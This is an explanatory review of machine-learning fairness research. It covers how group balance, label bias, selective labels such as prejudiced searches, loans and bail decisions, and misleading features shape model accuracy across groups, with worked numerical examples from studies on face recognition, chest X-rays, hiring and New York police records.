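Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data. Much of the opposing evidence comes from face analysis. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit found that commercial systems misclassified darker-skinned women more than any other group. According to *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), companies responded by collecting more data from the groups with high error rates, which reduced those errors and often raised overall accuracy. *D3G* (2025)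 reports that Karkkainen and Joo built a face data set balanced by race, gender and age, and that a classifier trained on it did better on new data sets with more non-White faces than usual.

The results are less consistent for face recognition, where a system decides whether two pictures show the same person. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) reports that accuracy varied most between races after training on a single race and least after training on all of them. But *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) compared single-race training, an even split and 84 mixtures in between, and found that the even split did not give the most balanced results. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) also cites evidence that balancing the number of people or images has little effect on the accuracy gap.

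Whether a data set is balanced depends on how balance is measured. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) scores faces by how strongly they resemble each ethnic group, instead of giving each person a single label, and finds that a data set with equal numbers of people per label can still be unbalanced. In *SynthFaces* (2026), a model trained on a balanced set of artificial faces had an average racial error ratio of 1.10, where 1 is parity, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another artificial set, but the first model was less accurate overall. The two sets differ in more than their balance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either difference is due to balance.

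The chest X-ray studies use the same NIH images as Ceccon and colleagues, so their results are easier to compare. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease fixed. They measured how well the model ranked diseased patients above healthy ones, separately for each sex. When a sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the model did significantly worse on it than a model trained on equal numbers of men and women. The model trained on equal numbers did as well on each sex as a model trained only on that sex.

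These findings point in the same direction as those of Ceccon and colleagues, who found that removing all women from the training data lowered the detection rate for diseased women from 44 to 39 per cent and left the rate for men almost unchanged. They call this effect small because they compare it with the effect of false labels, but a drop of five percentage points may matter a good deal to patients whose disease is missed.

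Balancing the sexes in the training data doesn't always remove the difference in accuracy. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because a few patients had dozens of scans and could dominate the training. The share of women in the training data mattered a lot for some diseases. But for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH images, the models did better on men even when trained only on images of women. In CheXpert, another X-ray collection, they did better on women.

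Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue caused the gaps by hiding parts of the lung. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can mislead human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping off the lower two-fifths of each image, but the gaps remained. A physical cause should also have had similar effects in both collections, but in a further test with pneumothorax, large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. So the cause is probably how the NIH collection was put together or labelled, which a different mix of training patients can't correct.

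### When the groups need different rules

Missing cases matter most when the features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups. Suppose only 30 per cent of frequent job-changers in group A repay their loans. In group B, where many people do seasonal work, 70 per cent of them repay. A model trained only on group A refuses all of group B's job-changers, though most would repay. If job-changers repaid at the same rate in both groups, group A's records would be enough. If the data include group B and the model can tell the groups apart, it can learn the difference from a modest number of cases. That may be why removing 80 per cent of a group had so little effect in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it gives all job-changers the same score, and the bank refuses them all unless more than half of them come from group B.

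Rolf and colleagues describe both situations with one formula. If a data set has n cases, of which n_g come from group g, they model the error rate on that group as approximately

σ²/n_gᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ.

The first term falls as the group's own data grow, the second falls as anyone's data grow, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cases, 1,000 of them from group B, and p and q are both one half. If only the group's own data help (σ = 1, τ = 0), deleting 800 of group B's cases raises its error above δ from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points. If data from any group help equally (σ = 0, τ = 1), the same deletion raises it from 1.00 to 1.04. Rolf and colleagues also show that when extra data are equally useful to every group, the mix with the lowest error for the whole population has a larger share of the minority than the population does.

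Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, built an artificial population in which one can calculate the effect of such differences. Each person is a point x in a space of d features, and the two groups form overlapping clouds of points. A linear rule for each group sets the true label:

y = sign(W_g · x/√d + b_g).

W_g sets how much each feature counts in group g, and b_g sets how common positive labels are. The similarity of the two rules is (W₊ · W₋)/d, which is 1 when the features count in the same way for both groups. A single linear classifier is trained on data from both groups. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the model for very large data sets using a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, and checked the results against simulations.

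When the rules differ between the groups and one group is small, the classifier mostly fits the larger group, and its accuracy on the smaller group can fall below 80 per cent of its accuracy on the larger one. A gap can appear even when the rules are identical, if group membership correlates with the outcome, and scarce data make the gap worse. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, because the classifier needs more examples of a group whose members vary more. A group whose members are very alike can get the higher accuracy even if it supplies only a tenth of the data.

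In this model, using separate classifiers for the two groups usually makes things worse for the smaller group. When the two groups' rules are similar enough and the data set isn't tiny, the small group gains more from the large group's data than it loses by sharing a classifier. The model leaves out most of the correlations between features found in real data, so it shows which differences can cause a gap but can't predict how large the gap will be in a hospital or a bank.

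Features can also be more informative about one group than the other. In *Unfair AI*, Haider and Clifton imagine a college where the best predictor of success is test scores for one group of applicants and grades for another, with grades being the less accurate of the two. They simulated groups of equal size with equal success rates and correct labels. When a quarter of each group deserved admission, a simple classifier accepted 21 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second. When three-quarters deserved it, the classifier accepted 78 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second. Adding more applicants from either group to the data would not make grades a better predictor.

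A test on real data supports the idea that a group's share of the training data matters only under certain conditions. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on general data and trained them further on data sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. In one chest X-ray collection, the model did as well on older patients when this further training included no images of them as when it included only images of them. In a collection of skin images from several sources, the model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share: how rare the group had been in the earlier training, how badly the model did on it at the start, and how uneven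 its labels were.

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the two groups differently. They prove part of this for a simple case in which developers retrain only the last layer. Changing the groups' shares then can't greatly change the model's accuracy on either group if its internal representations of both groups are nearly the same among people with the same true label. In their experiments, the more separately a model represented the groups, the more sensitive it tended to be to their shares. But two groups can be easy to tell apart even when the same rule for predicting the label works for both. Jones and colleagues could predict patients' age group with an AUC of 0.93 from the same X-ray collection in which the share of older patients made no difference to Alloula and colleagues' model.

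### When leaving a group out serves it better

Label bias makes the features relate to the recorded outcome differently in the two groups, even if the true relationship is the same. A model learns this false difference if its training data includes group B's records, but not if it is trained only on group A. Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and compared the gap between the groups with and without that group in the training data. Leaving the group out gave the smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. The only difference clearly larger than the variation between training runs was for marital status in the Adult dataset, where leaving the group out made the gap 13 points smaller. But in that comparison, leaving the group out narrowed the gap even without added label bias. So mild label bias can cancel the benefit of including a group,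 but the evidence that it often makes inclusion harmful is weak.

A developer who finds that a feature works differently in group B therefore needs to know why. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, distinguish differences in how a condition presents, how common it is, and how people or software label it. For example, clinics in different places may refer patients for a scan at different stages of a disease, so the disease looks different in the images. More images from the underrepresented clinics would help in that case. Labels may also be less accurate for one group, for example if a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports makes more mistakes in one language than in another. More images with the same faulty labels could make a model trained on them worse for the patients the extra images were meant to help.

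The injection experiments can't show which kind of difference the original records contain, because the test data come from those same records. Software extracted the diagnoses in the NIH collection from written reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs that many scans labelled as disease-free were mislabelled. If such errors are more common for one sex, they affect the test data as well as the training data. Ceccon and colleagues recommend collecting several different labels for the same cases, and using scarce, carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group to test models before using it to train them. They also warn developers that the study's results are not a reason to stop including such groups.

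## Can a model trained on discriminatory decisions favour the group that was discriminated against?

It can, if the discrimination determined whose outcomes were recorded but left the recorded outcomes correct. This can happen with selective labels, which exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker chose. They arise in policing, hiring and bail as well as lending. For instance, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper on risk scores and other predictions, points out that American bail decisions hide some of the outcomes that courts want risk scores to predict, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date.

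Rambachan and Roth studied such selective labels when the decision-maker is prejudiced. In their main model, more prejudice against a group makes the trained algorithm more favourable to that group, which they call *bias reversal*. They use the example of police searches and make three assumptions. First, the data show whether a person carried contraband only if an officer searched that person. Second, officers apply a lower bar for searching one group, as if each search of a member brought them an extra reward, which economists call *taste-based discrimination*. Third, officers notice things that help to predict contraband but are not recorded in the data, such as how a person behaves.

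Suppose that in both group A and group B, half of the people whom police stop seem calm and half seem nervous. In each group, 5 per cent of the calm people and 25 per cent of the nervous people carry contraband, so the true rate is 15 per cent. An unprejudiced officer searches people only when the chance of a find is at least 20 per cent, and so searches only the nervous. The records don't include behaviour, so they show only that 25 per cent of searches in each group found contraband. A prejudiced officer applies the same 20 per cent threshold to group A but a 3 per cent threshold to group B, and so searches everyone in group B. The records now show finds in 25 per cent of searches in group A and 15 per cent in group B.

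A model that learns from the prejudiced officer's searches therefore rates group B as less risky. If the police replaced the officer with this model and kept the 20 per cent bar, they would search everyone in group A and nobody in group B. This reversal comes from how the officer chose whom to search, not from any correction for prejudice in the model. The officer searched everyone in group B, which happened to produce a representative sample, but searched only nervous people in group A.

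### The theorem and its proof

In Rambachan and Roth's notation, an officer searches a person when

P(contraband, given everything the officer sees) ≥ c − τR,

where c is the cost of a search relative to the value of a find, R is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and τ (tau) is the strength of the prejudice. In the example c is 0.20 and the prejudiced officer's τ is 0.17. The theorem concerns people with the same recorded features. Among those in group B whom officers search, the share carrying contraband never rises as τ grows. In group A it stays the same.

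Among members of group B with the same recorded features, the officer searches everyone whose risk, in the officer's judgement, is above the bar. Lowering the bar adds only people the officer considers less risky than everyone already being searched, so it can't raise the average risk of those searched. It may leave the average unchanged, though. In the example, a bar of 10 per cent for group B adds nobody, so a prejudice of that strength has no effect on the model.

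Rambachan and Roth's result also holds when officers misjudge risk at random, provided their errors are independent of the true risk and follow a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution. The resulting model may still be too harsh on group B, but a model trained on unprejudiced searches would have been at least as harsh.

### How the choice of label brings the bias back

The developer could instead use the same searches to train a model to predict the officer's decision to search. Rambachan and Roth describe this approach as common in automated hiring, where the model learns whom recruiters picked. The developer could also count everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing, much as the developer of a medical model might count untested patients as healthy.

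| What the model predicts | Training records | Group A | Group B, unprejudiced officer | Group B, prejudiced officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Searched people only | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| A search | Everyone stopped | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone stopped | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

With either alternative label, prejudice raises group B's score, and Rambachan and Roth prove that it can never lower the score. When the model predicts contraband among searched people, prejudice changes only who is in the sample, and every label is correct. With the two alternative labels, the sample includes everyone, and prejudice changes the labels. So in their theoretical model, bias reverses if prejudice affects only who enters the sample, and the trained model inherits the bias if prejudice corrupts the labels.

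In the 1980s, an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to reproduce earlier selectors' choices among applicants. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, found that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) presents this as a case of biased training data. But according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), the employee deliberately gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants to make the program match the selectors. A modern model trained to predict selectors' decisions could learn such weights without anyone choosing them.

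### Lending and hiring, where prejudice yields fewer records

The reversal also occurs in lending, even though a prejudiced bank lends to fewer people in group B, while a prejudiced officer searches more of them. It occurs because the few who get loans had to meet a higher standard. Suppose half the applicants in each group make a good impression in an interview, and 90 per cent of them would repay, compared with 60 per cent of the other half. The true repayment rate is then 75 per cent in both groups. A loan officer lends to everyone in group A but, in group B, only to people who made a good impression. The data contain no record of the interview.

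| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among borrowers | 75% | 90% |
| Getting a loan | 100% | 50% |
| Getting a loan and repaying it | 75% | 45% |

The prediction in the first row is too favourable to group B. If the bank lends to applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is above 80 per cent, it will lend to everyone in group B, expecting a tenth of them to default, but a quarter will. In the police example, the prejudice made the prediction for group B both more favourable and more accurate, because it removed the selection. If the bank instead counts refused applicants as defaulters, group B's score falls to 45 per cent, and with a cut-off of 50 per cent the bank refuses the whole group.

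Conversely, if loan officers apply a lower standard to group B to make up for past discrimination, the records will include weaker borrowers from that group, and the model's scores for the group will fall. Rambachan and Roth note that a model trained on data from affirmative action could therefore be biased against the group the policy was meant to help.

A firm may have a financial reason to prefer one label over the other. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two models that an unprejudiced firm could train on a prejudiced manager's hiring records. One predicts whether the people hired turn out to be qualified, which reverses the bias, and the other predicts whom the manager would hire, which inherits it. Jin proves that the two are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The reversing model is more profitable below that level and the inheriting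 model above it, so even an unprejudiced firm could profit from continuing the discrimination where it was most severe. This is probably because a very prejudiced manager hires only outstanding members of the group, so the reversing model overrates all the others and the firm hires too many unqualified people.

### A simulation with New York police records

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches, because the other stops don't show whether the person had contraband, and they limited these to searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people. They fitted a logistic regression to one part of these records to predict contraband from the person's race, age, gender and build, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the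 stop, such as a suspicious object.

They then used its predictions to simulate prejudiced officers on the rest of the records. They cancelled every search with a predicted risk below a threshold, and varied how much lower the threshold was for Black people. They always kept half the searches, of which 80 to 95 per cent involved Black people. Finally, they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons, which represented the hidden information.

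As the simulated prejudice grew, fewer Black people ranked in the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted contraband among searched people, and more did when it predicted either the search itself or a search that found contraband. All three results match the theorems. However, the simulation always kept half the searches, so a lower bar for searching Black people meant a higher bar for searching white people. That would raise white people's scores in the first model, so fewer Black people may have ranked in its top half partly for that reason, and not only because their own scores fell.

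The simulation shows that the effect still occurs with a limited sample and an ordinary model. It can't show that real officers discriminate in this way, because Rambachan and Roth programmed the simulated officers to do so.

### When the reversal fails

Errors in the recorded outcome can cancel the reversal. Rambachan and Roth mention officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore evidence against white people. In the worked example, the prejudiced officer finds contraband on 15 per cent of the group B members searched. If the officer also falsely reported finds on 12 per cent of the innocent people searched in that group, the recorded rate would return to 25 per cent and the reversal would disappear. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts: a difference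 in true rates, a difference in measurement error in the outcome, and a difference in the model's own errors. Bias reversal depends on which people a model learns from, and it does not protect against an outcome that is wrong for one group, as when a hospital uses health costs to stand for medical need. They consider it an open question how the two effects trade off.

The result also depends on the kind of prejudice. A loan officer who wrongly believes that everyone in group B is 30 percentage points less likely to repay behaves like one who dislikes the group, because both rank its members correctly but hold them to too high a standard. But suppose the officer interviews group A carefully and lends to the half who impress, while barely looking at group B and lending to a random quarter. In the resulting records, 90 per cent of group A's borrowers repay and 75 per cent of group B's do, although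 the groups as a whole are equally reliable. A model trained on these records disfavours group B, even though every label is correct and the prejudice affects only who enters the sample. Bartos and colleagues found this kind of discrimination in a study of hiring in Eastern Europe, where managers paid less attention to CVs with Roma-sounding names. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

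Rambachan and Roth's main theorem also assumes that the model can use group membership. If it can't, the outcome depends on whether the other features reveal the group. Suppose nearly everyone in group A lives in the north of a city and nearly everyone in group B lives in the south. If prejudiced officers carry out their extra searches on members of group B in the south, the fruitless searches lower southerners' risk scores, and group B benefits as before. But if they carry them out on the few members of group B in the north, the searches lower northerners' scores, which mostly benefits group A. Features that strongly predict group membership can therefore help a disadvantaged group as well as harm it. They conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

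The experiments with flipped labels showed that strong proxies do harm when the labels are biased, but correct labels don't guarantee equal treatment. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers an experiment in which researchers edit the same application to look as if it came from a man or from a woman. Even a model trained on correct labels can give the two versions different scores.

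### Evidence from hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs. Li and colleagues trained a model only on interviewed applicants, to predict who would be hired after an interview. They avoided the two alternative labels partly because of Rambachan and Roth's results. Even so, the model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic people among interviewees from 9.4 to 4.2 per cent, while raising the share of women from 34 to 41 per cent.

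This company didn't meet one of the conditions for reversal, which is that recruiters have useful information the data omits. Its recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the data. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' choices did no better in interviews than lenient recruiters' choices. If recruiters' private impressions had helped them pick good candidates, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better. Without useful hidden information, raising the bar for a group doesn't make its interviewees look better than their CVs suggest.

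The missing condition explains why there might be no reversal, but it doesn't explain the fall to 4.2 per cent. Managers decided whom to hire after the interviews, so the label itself may be biased, and the model had few Black and Hispanic applicants to learn from because the company had interviewed few of them. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the model with one trained on less prejudiced decisions. Li and colleagues compared theirs with the company's recruiters, and no records of less prejudiced decisions existed.

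A second model added a bonus to the scores of applicants unlike those in its training data, so that the company would learn about people it seldom interviewed. This raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3 per cent. Li and colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of the applicants it chose would have been hired, compared with 32 per cent for the first model and 10 per cent for the recruiters.

Cowgill (2020), *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about a label that passes bias on according to Rambachan and Roth's theorem. In Cowgill's theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate, and the data record everyone who isn't interviewed as a failure. Suppose the better type passes 30 per cent of interviews and the worse type 10 per cent, but a biased recruiter picks the better type only one time in five. The data then record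 success for 0.2 × 30 = 6 per cent of the better type and 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent of the worse type, so the model always picks the worse type. If the recruiter is a little less consistent and picks the better type three times in ten, the figures are 9 and 7 per cent, and the model always picks the better type.

Random inconsistency in human decisions thus works as an accidental experiment. If there is too little of it, replacing the recruiter with a model increases the bias, because the model removes the occasional lucky exception. With enough inconsistency, the model is less biased than the recruiter, although its scores still understate how much better the stronger candidates are. So a model can inherit bias, compared with one trained on fair decisions, and still treat a group better than the people it replaces.

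Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a company hiring software engineers, in which a model randomly overruled human screeners. The model chose more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. Candidates whom only the model picked were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those whom the screeners also picked. The effects were strongest among candidates whom recruiters had usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The model's weights did not reliably show who gained from it. A model with a negative weight on inexperience can still help inexperienced applicants if the recruiters had penalised them more.

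### Evidence from bail

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues use bail to explain why bias might reverse. If judges apply a stricter standard to Black defendants, the Black defendants they release should be safer than they would be under an equal standard. A model trained on released defendants should then rate Black defendants as less risky than it otherwise would. They compare the model to a firm that, in the economist Gary Becker's theory of discrimination, profits by hiring good workers whom prejudiced competitors turn away.

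Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied New York arraignments from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 76 per cent of white defendants and 69 per cent of Black defendants. They trained a conventional model on the released defendants, without race as a feature, to predict misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same tendency to misconduct.

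Arnold and colleagues estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by using the near-random assignment of judges, some of whom released more than 85 per cent of defendants. They compared judges with different release rates and extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the model's average squared error by about 12.5 per cent but hardly changed the racial gap. The gap came from the features the model used. For example, Black defendants had more prior felony convictions than white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave on release, and the model rated defendants with more convictions as riskier.

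So selective labels made this model less accurate without doing much to help or harm Black defendants as a group. Any reversal was too weak to offset the bias in the features. Among released defendants, the rate of recorded misconduct was 34 per cent for Black people and 27 per cent for white people, though a stricter standard for releasing Black defendants may have narrowed the gap.

### Checking fairness when outcomes are missing

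A bank that knows only its borrowers' outcomes can't use them to measure the gap in true positive rates between two groups. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100 per cent in both groups and the gap is always zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) and show that other comparisons restricted to accepted people can mislead in the same way.

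The bank might instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. For a comparison of repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

estimated gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A),

where each gap is group B's rate minus group A's, r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those it refuses. In the lending example, the bank refuses half of group B, and the model predicts that 90 per cent of them would repay when only 60 per cent would. It refuses nobody in group A. The estimated gap is therefore 0.5 × 0.30, or 15 percentage points in group B's favour, when the true gap is zero.

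Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the error for refused applicants from accepted ones with similar features, and their method also accepts some people partly to learn more. In partly simulated tests, it performed almost as well as a method that knew every outcome. But they assume that the lending decision carries no information about repayment beyond the recorded features. That assumption fails in the example, because the loan officer also saw the interviews. Arnold and colleagues' method can handle such hidden information, but applicants must be assigned almost at random to decision-makers, some of whom must accept nearly everyone.

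## When does a model rely on a misleading feature, and when does it ignore it?

A misleading feature in the training data, such as the university in Gu and Oelke's hiring example, can bias a model even when every label is correct and no outcome is missing. But models also ignore many features that correlate with the outcome in their training data, even some that correlate strongly.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this by swapping the task. They coloured the MNIST digits so that 99 per cent of the training images were *matched*, meaning that the digit had its usual colour, and the other 1 per cent had a different colour. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, then tested both on balanced images, where every digit appears equally often in every colour. They did the same with photographs of objects, pairing each kind of object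 with a kind of visual corruption.

| Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy after training on matched data | Accuracy after training on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50% | 96% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the object | Corruption | 23% | 80% |
| Name the corruption | Object | 98% | 99.6% |

Digit and colour are equally correlated in both tasks, but the correlation halves accuracy when the network must recognise digits and barely changes it when the network must recognise colours. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on balanced data, and *benign* if it doesn't. They argue that a bias is malignant only when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the true one. Colour is easier to learn than the shape of a digit, so the correlation misleads only the network that should learn shapes.

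To avoid circularity, this explanation needs evidence that colour is easier to learn besides the fact that networks end up using it. Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, during training. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on matched images soon fell to almost zero. The loss on unmatched images rose at first, and started to fall only when the loss on matched images was nearly gone. The network was evidently learning to name digits by their colour, so it grew more confident in wrong answers about the unmatched images. When the task was to name the colour, the losses on matched and unmatched images followed almost the same curve.

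They then used this timing to reduce the bias. They trained one network in a way that exaggerates whatever it finds easy, and a second network alongside it that gives each image the weight

(first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

If the first network has a loss of 3 on an unmatched image and the second has a loss of 1, the image gets a weight of 0.75. A matched image with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 gets a weight of only 0.2. The second network therefore learns mostly from images that can't be classified by colour, and nobody has to identify colour as the misleading feature. When 99 per cent of the images were matched, the second network was 74 per cent accurate on balanced data, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary network.

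The ordinary network's accuracy also depended heavily on how many images were unmatched:

| Matched training images | Unmatched images per 10,000 | Accuracy on balanced images | Accuracy on unmatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 78% | 75% |
| 98% | 200 | 62% | 58% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% | 45% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 35% | 28% |

Raising the share of matched digits from 95 to 99.5 per cent removes nine-tenths of the examples that show colour to be unreliable. At 95 per cent, the network still named three-quarters of the unmatched digits correctly, so it was using both shape and colour.

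### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that the phrase "easier to learn" can conflate. *Predictivity* is how well a feature indicates the outcome in the training data, measured as the share of cases it alone gets right. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. In a bank's records, a fact repeated in ten columns is more available than one in a single column, even if both predict repayment equally well.

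The researchers created data with one true and one misleading feature and varied the two properties separately. The true feature alone predicted the correct label in 90 per cent of cases. They made the misleading feature more available by multiplying its size in the input. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the misleading feature than the best possible classifier for the same data would.

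When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the misleading feature was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks relied on the misleading feature more than shallower ones did. When the misleading feature was 32 times the size of the true one, networks with nonlinear units, which can respond to combinations and thresholds, over-relied on it more than linear networks did.

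Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for simple nonlinear networks. These networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ, where μ measures how far apart the feature's averages are for the two outcomes. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, a network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other. In linear networks, availability makes no difference.

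However, a linear model can still fail because of a misleading feature. Hermann and colleagues measure only how much a model relies on a feature beyond what the training data justify. If university helps to predict success in a company's old records, the best classifier for those records uses it. A linear model that gives university the same weight as that classifier does has no excess reliance, but it will misjudge applicants if the correlation disappears.

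Their tests on images gave similar results. A network that had to classify images by the colour of a square relied too much on the colour of a circle when the circle was larger, even when the circle's colour was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds in unusual surroundings.

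### When a perfect correlation has little effect

If a model can't easily extract a feature, even a perfect correlation with the label may do little harm. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained models to find tumours in slices of real breast MRI scans. In one experiment, they chose the training images so that every image with a tumour came from a white patient and every image without one from an Asian patient. The validation images had the same correlation, but the test images came from randomly selected patients. They repeated this for other features of the patients and the scans.

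| Feature perfectly correlated with tumours | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT-B, validation | ViT-B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (smallest random sample) | 71% | 77% | 75% | 79% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Scanner's magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

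A model that relies on the misleading feature does much better on the validation images than on the test images. By that measure, both models relied almost entirely on the scanner's field strength and the image's orientation, and neither relied noticeably on the type of surgery. Ethnicity had an intermediate effect. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, relied on menopausal status much more than ViT-B, a transformer, although both were trained on the same images. Some of the small drops in test accuracy may instead be due to a shortage of images, since the experiment on ethnicity used fewer than even the smallest random sample.

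A person can't judge a feature's availability by looking. Won and colleagues say that images from the two types of scanner can't be told apart by eye, yet the models separated them almost perfectly.

### How strong must a misleading feature be?

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition under which a misleading feature dominates early training. The proof is for a simplified neural network, but a linear model with two inputs is enough to show the reasoning.

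Let y be the true label, either +1 or −1. The first input is c × y, so it always points to the right answer. The second input is s × a, where a is also +1 or −1 and equals y in a share α (alpha) of the training cases. The numbers c and s set the sizes of the inputs. The model's score is

w_c × c × y + w_s × s × a,

and both weights, w_c and w_s, start at zero. Training then changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss.

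At the start of training, the model gives each label probability 1/2 in every case. Under the usual logistic loss, each case therefore changes each weight in proportion to half the product of the input and the label. For the true feature, y × y is always 1, so its weight grows at the rate c/2. For the misleading feature, a × y is +1 in the matched cases and −1 in the others. Its average is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, so the weight grows at the rate s(2α − 1)/2. If 90 of 100 cases match, 90 raise the weight and 10 lower it, so the net effect is that of 80 matched cases.

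Multiplying each rate by the size of the input gives the effect on the score. The true feature moves the score towards the right answer at the rate c²/2, and the misleading feature moves it towards a at the rate s²(2α − 1)/2. Fazla and Hashemi call the two features' strengths β_c and β_s, which in this example are c² and s². In an unmatched case the features pull in opposite directions, and the score moves the wrong way if

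β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

| Share of matched cases (α) | 2α − 1 | How many times as strong the misleading feature must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No strength is enough |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The condition also explains the results of the swapped tasks. Since 2α − 1 is never more than 1, a misleading feature can dominate only if it is stronger than the true one. So if colour is strong enough to dominate shape, shape can't dominate colour when the two swap roles.

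Several misleading features can together outweigh the true feature even when none could alone. Suppose a bank's records contain three misleading features, each as strong as the true one and matching it in 70 per cent of cases. Each has a pull of 0.4 on the score, against 1 for the true feature. For an applicant about whom all three are wrong, the combined pull is 1.2, so training at first moves the score the wrong way. Fazla and Hashemi also prove this additive version, and another in which strength varies from case to case.

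The proof assumes that separate parts of the network process the two features, and it covers only the beginning of training. Fazla and Hashemi report that a small linear model behaved as the condition predicts. But they set the size of each input equal to the feature's strength, whereas the derivation above defines strength as the square of size, so the test supports the general pattern better than it supports the exact boundary. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found that its response to the background alone developed much faster than its response to the bird alone.

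### Whether the true feature catches up

A misleading feature that dominates early in training may or may not remain dominant. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a nonlinear network with a harder true rule. The label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input is misleading but simple, because it matches the label in most cases.

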